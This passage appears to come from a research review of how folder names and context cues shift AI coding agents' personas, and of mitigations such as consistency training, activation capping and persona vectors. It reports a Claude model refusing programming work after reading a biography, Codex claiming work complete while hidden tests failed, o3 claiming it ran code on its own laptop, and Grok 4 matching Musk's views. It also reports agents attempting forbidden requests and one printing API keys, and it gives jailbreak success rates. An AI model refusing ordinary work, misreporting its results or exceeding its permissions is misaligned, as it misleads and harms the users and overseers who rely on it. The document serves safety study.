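Grok 4 also searched when asked for its opinions. Asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But because it identified itself as xAI's Grok 4, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject in order to match the company's position. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that the news agency saw this behaviour when it asked Grok whether we should colonise Mars. Willison had suggested that Grok had "a weird sense of identity" and that the behaviour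 was probably unintended.

xAI responded by changing the system prompt. One new line told Grok 4 to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another said that the model couldn't trust outside sources about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and should avoid searching for them. xAI later extended this to cases where a user asks for a search. The second line works at two points, because it discourages the search and also tells the model to disregard whatever a search finds. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's claim that the searches for Musk's opinions have stopped. xAI's statement gave no figures for how often either problem occurred.

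The evidence account closely fits xAI's explanation, because Grok 4 lacked a fact, looked for it and drew a conclusion. Grok 4 mistakenly treated what people wrote about something called Grok as reliable information about itself. But the first two accounts predict nearly the same answer here, because when the task is to describe the speaker, evidence about the task is also evidence about the speaker. The habit account explains why the model searched, since training rewards models for looking up facts they don't know. It doesn't explain why Grok 4 chose Musk's opinions over anyone else's.

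We don't know how much of either persona Grok 4 adopted. Giving "MechaHitler" as its surname doesn't show that it adopted the character's values, and nobody tested whether it became more willing to help with harmful requests. Its searches for Musk's views affected its answers on controversial subjects, but it could have repeated his positions without sharing them, as a spokesperson can with an employer's.

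### Names and bodies from the setting

A harness can also give a model its name directly, for example in an environment block. A model that repeats this name when asked what it is has only read it from the block. To find out whether the name affects the persona, researchers would have to put a false name in the block and check whether anything changes besides the name the model gives, such as its manner or its refusals.

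The setting can also supply the rest of an identity. *The persona selection model* mentions a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It also mentions that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes copying numbers from the screen by hand.

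Marks and his co-authors think that a network fills in details about the assistant from the people in its training data, and a shopkeeper or a programmer usually has a body. The habit account explains the details just as simply, since people who write about deliveries or debugging often mention such things. In both cases the details seem to have come from the job, and neither model took its name from the software around it.

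## How the influence of surroundings can be reduced, and at what cost

A developer can reduce the influence of names and files before they reach the model, in the prompt, in training, or inside the network while it runs. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from richer cues than a directory name, such as a user's stated opinion or a whole coding session, so it shows what a measure can do in principle but not how much it would help with a folder called `scratch`.

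### Neutral names and filtered context

The simplest measure is to show the model a name with no relevant meaning, as Contrast Security did when it replaced `vulnfactory` with `work`. This doesn't require renaming anything on disk, because a harness can run the agent in a container (a sealed-off environment on the same computer) where the project appears as `/workspace`. Every listing and error message then shows the neutral path.

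The old name usually remains elsewhere, such as in the README, the package name or the git repository's address. Names inside the code, such as `secure_create_user`, are part of the program, so changing them means editing it. Even a neutral name like `/workspace` could trigger trained habits if a developer's training tasks all ran in a folder with that name.

A stricter measure is an allow-list, which names the only details the harness may pass on. A coding agent needs the operating system, the shell and paths relative to the project's top folder, but it rarely needs the user's name, the neighbouring repositories or the full path. A block-list instead removes known problems and lets everything else through, including problems nobody anticipated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, used a block-list to keep their runs comparable. Before each run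 they removed the environment variables whose names began with any of nine prefixes, such as `OPENAI` and `AWS_`, along with eight other variables.

In Dhuri's study of four coding agents, the setup left API keys (passwords for online services) from four companies in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four keys when it listed its environment. In three other runs, an agent listed the running processes and saw parts of the system running the experiment. An allow-list for the startup message wouldn't have prevented this, because an agent that can run commands can look these details up, so the list has to cover the container as well.

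Tool output is harder to filter because the agent needs most of it. Existing filters mainly look for planted instructions, and a listing that shows `exploit.py` and `flag.txt` contains none. Making these filters stricter wouldn't help, because a name affects the model through the model's associations with it rather than the form of the text. Harmless items can also have an effect together that none has alone, which is why content filters flagged only 3% of Kim and colleagues' inputs with accumulated facts. A filter for associations would have to predict how a particular model reacts to the whole context, and it would constantly raise alarms in any security company's repository.

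A harness could instead remove whatever the current task doesn't need, but it may remove something useful. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped real coding sessions at 25 points and had three models produce the next tool call. The models chose more accurate arguments with the session's own history than with an equally long history from an unrelated project. The benefit came mainly from points where the next step continued the same task, so the researchers attribute it to retained details such as file paths and error messages. When they counted unreadable or missing calls as failures, the benefit remained significant for only one of the three models.

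### Restating the persona

A developer can also leave the surroundings unchanged and tell the model who it is. An explicit statement should outweigh a hint, since an instruction to play Voldemort changed GPT-4.1's behaviour far more than 32 facts about him did, but no study has tested a stated persona against a conflicting folder name. Even a model told to be a careful assistant may wrongly infer from a name that a flaw is intentional. To prevent that, the prompt has to state facts about the job, such as that the code is going into production.

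Long sessions may weaken the assistant persona. Ding and colleagues studied 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex. At various points they copied the context and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length.

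After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause was probably coding work in general rather than any particular name. The size of the drift is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but the five judges disagreed even on its direction.

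Ding and colleagues then inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which raised the scores of nearly all the models almost to the maximum. This is weak evidence that the persona had returned, because the exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is the kind of answer the judge scored highly. The exchange also demonstrated a strict output format, and on other format tasks an exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

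The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and didn't grow afterwards. Condensing the conversation into a summary barely changed it, with an average change of −0.03 points across 169 summaries. A reminder given only after hours of work would therefore be too late to prevent the drift.

A reminder's content seems to matter more than its timing. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four judge models regularly rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms. Repeating the full persona reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%. Waiting to give the reminder until the ratings had drifted worked no better than giving it on a fixed schedule.

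The largest reduction, 87%, came from a separate model that compared the student's latest ratings with its early ones and wrote specific corrections. Leins and colleagues used the same ratings to measure success, so part of the reduction may come from coaching the model on the measure used to test it. Applying this method to an agent's persona would also require a comparable list of behaviours to monitor, and nobody has a validated one for qualities such as haste.

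### A sentence about which source to believe

The most direct instruction would tell the model that names are incidental and are not evidence of the work's purpose. Apparently nobody has tested such a sentence on its own. The closest evidence comes from Xu and Wu, who tested a sentence about conflict between a project's instruction file and its code.

The experiment used 40 small Python projects whose instruction files were out of date. For example, a file might specify `print` when all the existing code used logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature to each project, which required four or five choices between the old convention and the current one. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency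 in its final reply.

Without the sentence, 4.2% of the agents' choices matched the code and 90.1% matched the outdated file. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that report a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
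| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that pass the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code nearly always noticed that the outdated file conflicted with the code, and followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu's explanation is that the harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority. The extra sentence is also an instruction, and it specifically covers such conflicts.

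If this explanation is right, a name should matter most where the instructions don't address the question, and a sentence that settles the question should override the name. But the fix makes agents follow the surrounding code more closely rather than making them less sensitive to their surroundings. This helps when the file is out of date. If a team has just written down a new security rule but hasn't updated its old code, though, the same sentence would be an instruction to copy the old flaws. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was wrong.

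An instruction to ignore names is also harder to follow, because it doesn't tell the model what to do instead. The evidence on such instructions is less encouraging. Sun and colleagues warned against bringing in existing bugs, but a large security gap remained, and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to check the false names in a program failed in all 12 cases. Developers should therefore say what they want as well as what doesn't matter, for example "The folder names are arbitrary. Treat every flaw as real."

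### One rules file and four agents

The same sentence can also affect agents differently. Dhuri gave Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode identical rules files, and only Codex got much worse at the hidden tests. The cause was a clash between a rule to do exactly what the task asked and a rule that any handler a client might call twice must require an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request.

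Codex added the key where the task didn't call for it, while the other three agents followed the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex's own tests passed and it reported the work complete, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. The file included a rule to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so Codex's reading was defensible. A line about the persona or about names could cause similar surprises, so developers need to test it with each agent that will read it.

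Dhuri compared the rules file with a gate, a simple program between the agent and a mock online service that blocked forbidden requests. Agents tried to make such requests in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. The gate doesn't depend on how the agent understands its situation, so it still blocks a forbidden request if a folder name leads the agent to think it is only playing a game. But somebody has to list the forbidden actions in advance, and no such list covers careless code or a change of tone.

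### Training a model to ignore cues

Developers could also train the model itself to resist irrelevant cues. In consistency training, a model learns to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would to the same prompt without it. For example, it could learn to treat a task in a folder named `ctf-2026` as it would the same task in `work`. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

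The first version, bias-augmented consistency training, works on the model's words. The researchers record the model's answer to the clean prompt and train it to give that answer when the cue is present. The second version, activation consistency training, works on the network's internal activity. It minimises

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the activity of the model during training and h₀ that of the original model. The average runs over the network's layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

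The cues in these experiments were a user's wrong opinion and jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to avoid a refusal. On one set of jailbreaks, training on words reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, it answered 75.5% of these requests after training on words, and 5.7% of the jailbreaks worked. After training on activity, it answered 88.3%, but 38.1% of the jailbreaks worked.

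Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four kinds of consistency training to two small models, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models follow wrong hints less often. But on questions the models got wrong without a hint, the training reduced the influence of hints at the correct answer about as much as that of hints at another wrong answer.

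This follows from the method, because a model can satisfy the training by ignoring the hint. If trained on folder names, it might learn to ignore `old_do_not_use` along with `ctf-2026`. The comparison is limited because the researchers chose hints that gave no real evidence for an answer, whereas a folder name often does. A developer could therefore pair prompts only when the name shouldn't matter to the task. It is unknown whether a model would learn the distinction. When Gupta and colleagues tried to teach a model such a distinction by making the training answers depend on whether the hint was correct, the training mostly just became less effective.

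The position of a cue also poses a problem for agents. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Paths can appear anywhere in a coding session, so the training examples would need to show them in listings, error messages and the model's own earlier commands.

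The training weakened the hint's effect but did not remove the mechanism behind it. The remaining errors still depended on the same small part of the network, and resetting that part's activity to what it was without the hint corrected 60–91% of them.

### Training a character

Character training strengthens the persona that the model should keep, rather than teaching it to ignore particular cues. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes the constitution-based training that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, a public version of a method that AI companies already use. The paper reports that 11 example personas trained into three open models withstood challenges better than personas created by prompts or by steering the network's activity.

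They also tracked the training by measuring which traits a model's choices favored, rather than relying on its descriptions of itself. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. For example, these models held firm in Sturgeon and colleagues' test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a resistance to induced personas that may come from Anthropic's character training.

But a strong character doesn't ensure good judgement about the task. Opus 4.8 presumably had similar training, and it still turned down programming work after reading a librarian's biography. Training on chats may also fail to carry over to agent work, as happened with safety training in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. Any training fix can also create new triggers, as inoculation prompting did, so developers should test the trained model again in realistic folders.

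### The Assistant Axis

The remaining approach acts on the network while it runs. It uses the direction that *The Assistant Axis* reports between a model's default assistant and other characters. The researchers studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found the direction as follows:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
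2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also gave 1,200 answers as its usual self.
3. A judge model discarded the answers that didn't express the role.
4. For each role, the researchers averaged the network's activity over the remaining answers. The result is a long list of numbers called a role vector.
5. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the average for the usual assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

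The researchers had some reason to think this direction matters. In all three models, the role vectors differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like consultant and reviewer. The usual assistant was close to the consultant end.

They measured drift by projecting the model's activity during an answer onto the axis, which gives a single number for how assistant-like the activity is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed within the assistant's normal range when the topic was coding or writing, but moved far outside it when the topic was the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position.

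Capping prevents the number from falling below a chosen minimum. If h is the activity in one layer, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum, then

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the projection. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, the bracket is −3, so the formula adds three units along the axis and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is 12, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which was about the assistant's usual value, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

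Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many harmful answers remained, however. The jailbreaks originally worked 65–89% of the time, and a 60% cut from 80% would leave 32%. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat worse on new prompts. None of the benchmarks involved working as an agent.

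Capping might not do much about folder names. If a name makes the assistant hastier, the network's activity may stay within the normal range because the model is still acting as an assistant. Distance along the axis also doesn't show what kind of character the model has become. An angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Finally, capping requires control over the network's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

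It is also unclear how well one direction represents a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant. Ding and colleagues found that steering along an axis they tested didn't reproduce the drift their judges had scored. Their models also drifted during coding sessions, unlike those in *The Assistant Axis*, but the two studies used different models and measures, and the simulated coding chats in *The Assistant Axis* contained no long record of tool calls.

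Persona vectors could detect smaller changes, because each one tracks a single trait. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and *The Assistant Axis* builds on their work. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations, which researchers derive from a description of a trait, such as the tendency to flatter users or make things up. They can monitor activity along that direction during a conversation or use it to detect changes caused by fine-tuning. To test a folder name, they could run the same task under two names and compare the activations' average projections onto the vector for a trait such as recklessness.

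A difference would be a warning but not proof that the persona had changed, because reading about hacking might change the activity without changing how the model behaves. Researchers would first have to show that the projection predicts what the agent does.

### What an agent loses when it ignores its surroundings

Any of these measures can make an agent ignore its surroundings so thoroughly that it can't follow a project's conventions unless somebody writes them all down. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents rely on existing code. They built a small web application and asked agents to add an endpoint, an address at which a program answers requests. Six details each had two acceptable solutions, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text.

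Without relevant examples, all four models tested preferred the same solution for each detail. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, the agents used it too in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt had asked them to follow the project's conventions, so this is what a user would want.

The agents used location to judge which examples were relevant. They adopted a pattern 96% of the time when it appeared in three files about the same kind of data, but only 4% of the time when the three files were about another kind. Replacing all file names with neutral ones would make it harder for an agent to find the right examples.

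### Names as a means of steering

Some people want to use this influence deliberately. In Eicher and Irgolic's experiment, agents built more defensive software when the first functions had the prefix `secure_`. A project's maintainers could choose such names to steer every agent that later opens the code, whichever company made it. Names are practical for this because they stay in the code after a session ends, they work without access to anyone's system prompt, and agents sometimes spread them to new functions.

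The same advantages would help an attacker, and a steering name is hard to audit because it looks like any other name. Its effect is also imprecise, since the `secure_` agents added password fields nobody had requested. If maintainers call a function `secure_` to encourage better code later, a human reviewer may also assume the code is already secure.

A written rule is usually the better tool. When Zhu and colleagues asked for a solution that contradicted all the existing code, a written rule succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for a code example. In four open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 trials. Reviewers can also read, debate and delete a written rule. Good names still help agents and people understand code, but they should describe what the code does, and requirements for the agent should go in the instructions.

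### When an agent should adapt

Suppose Dana asks for a new endpoint in `ledger-api`, and every existing endpoint returns IDs as numbers. The agent would normally choose text, but it should use numbers here because either choice meets the request and consistency makes the code easier to use. If the agent has misread the convention, Dana can see the choice in the code and change it.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to free up disk space, and it finds a large database in a folder called `demo-data`. The name suggests that nobody needs the data, but `demo` might refer to tomorrow's client presentation, and there may be no backup. If losing wanted data is 200 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the formula from the `vulnfactory` case requires more than 99.5% certainty before the agent deletes the folder, so it should ask Dana first.

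An agent may act on a hint if the result would still be acceptable were the hint meaningless. Under this rule, a hint is enough to justify using numeric IDs but not deleting the database. The rule also explains why following a hint to take more care is safer than following a hint to take less. An agent that takes extra precautions in a folder called `production` wastes a little time if the name is out of date, but if it leaves a flaw unfixed in `vulnfactory` and the code is real, somebody may exploit the flaw. When a hint is not enough, the agent needs an explicit statement from someone entitled to make it, which fits OpenAI's rule that models should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise.

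An agent can apply the rule only if it notices that it is relying on a hint. Sun and colleagues' agents rarely mentioned the flaws they had copied but identified about 70% of them when asked, so current agents may need a prompt to notice. Before the agent finishes or does anything irreversible, a harness could prompt it to list the decisions that rest only on names or neighbouring files. Nobody has tested whether this would change what agents do.
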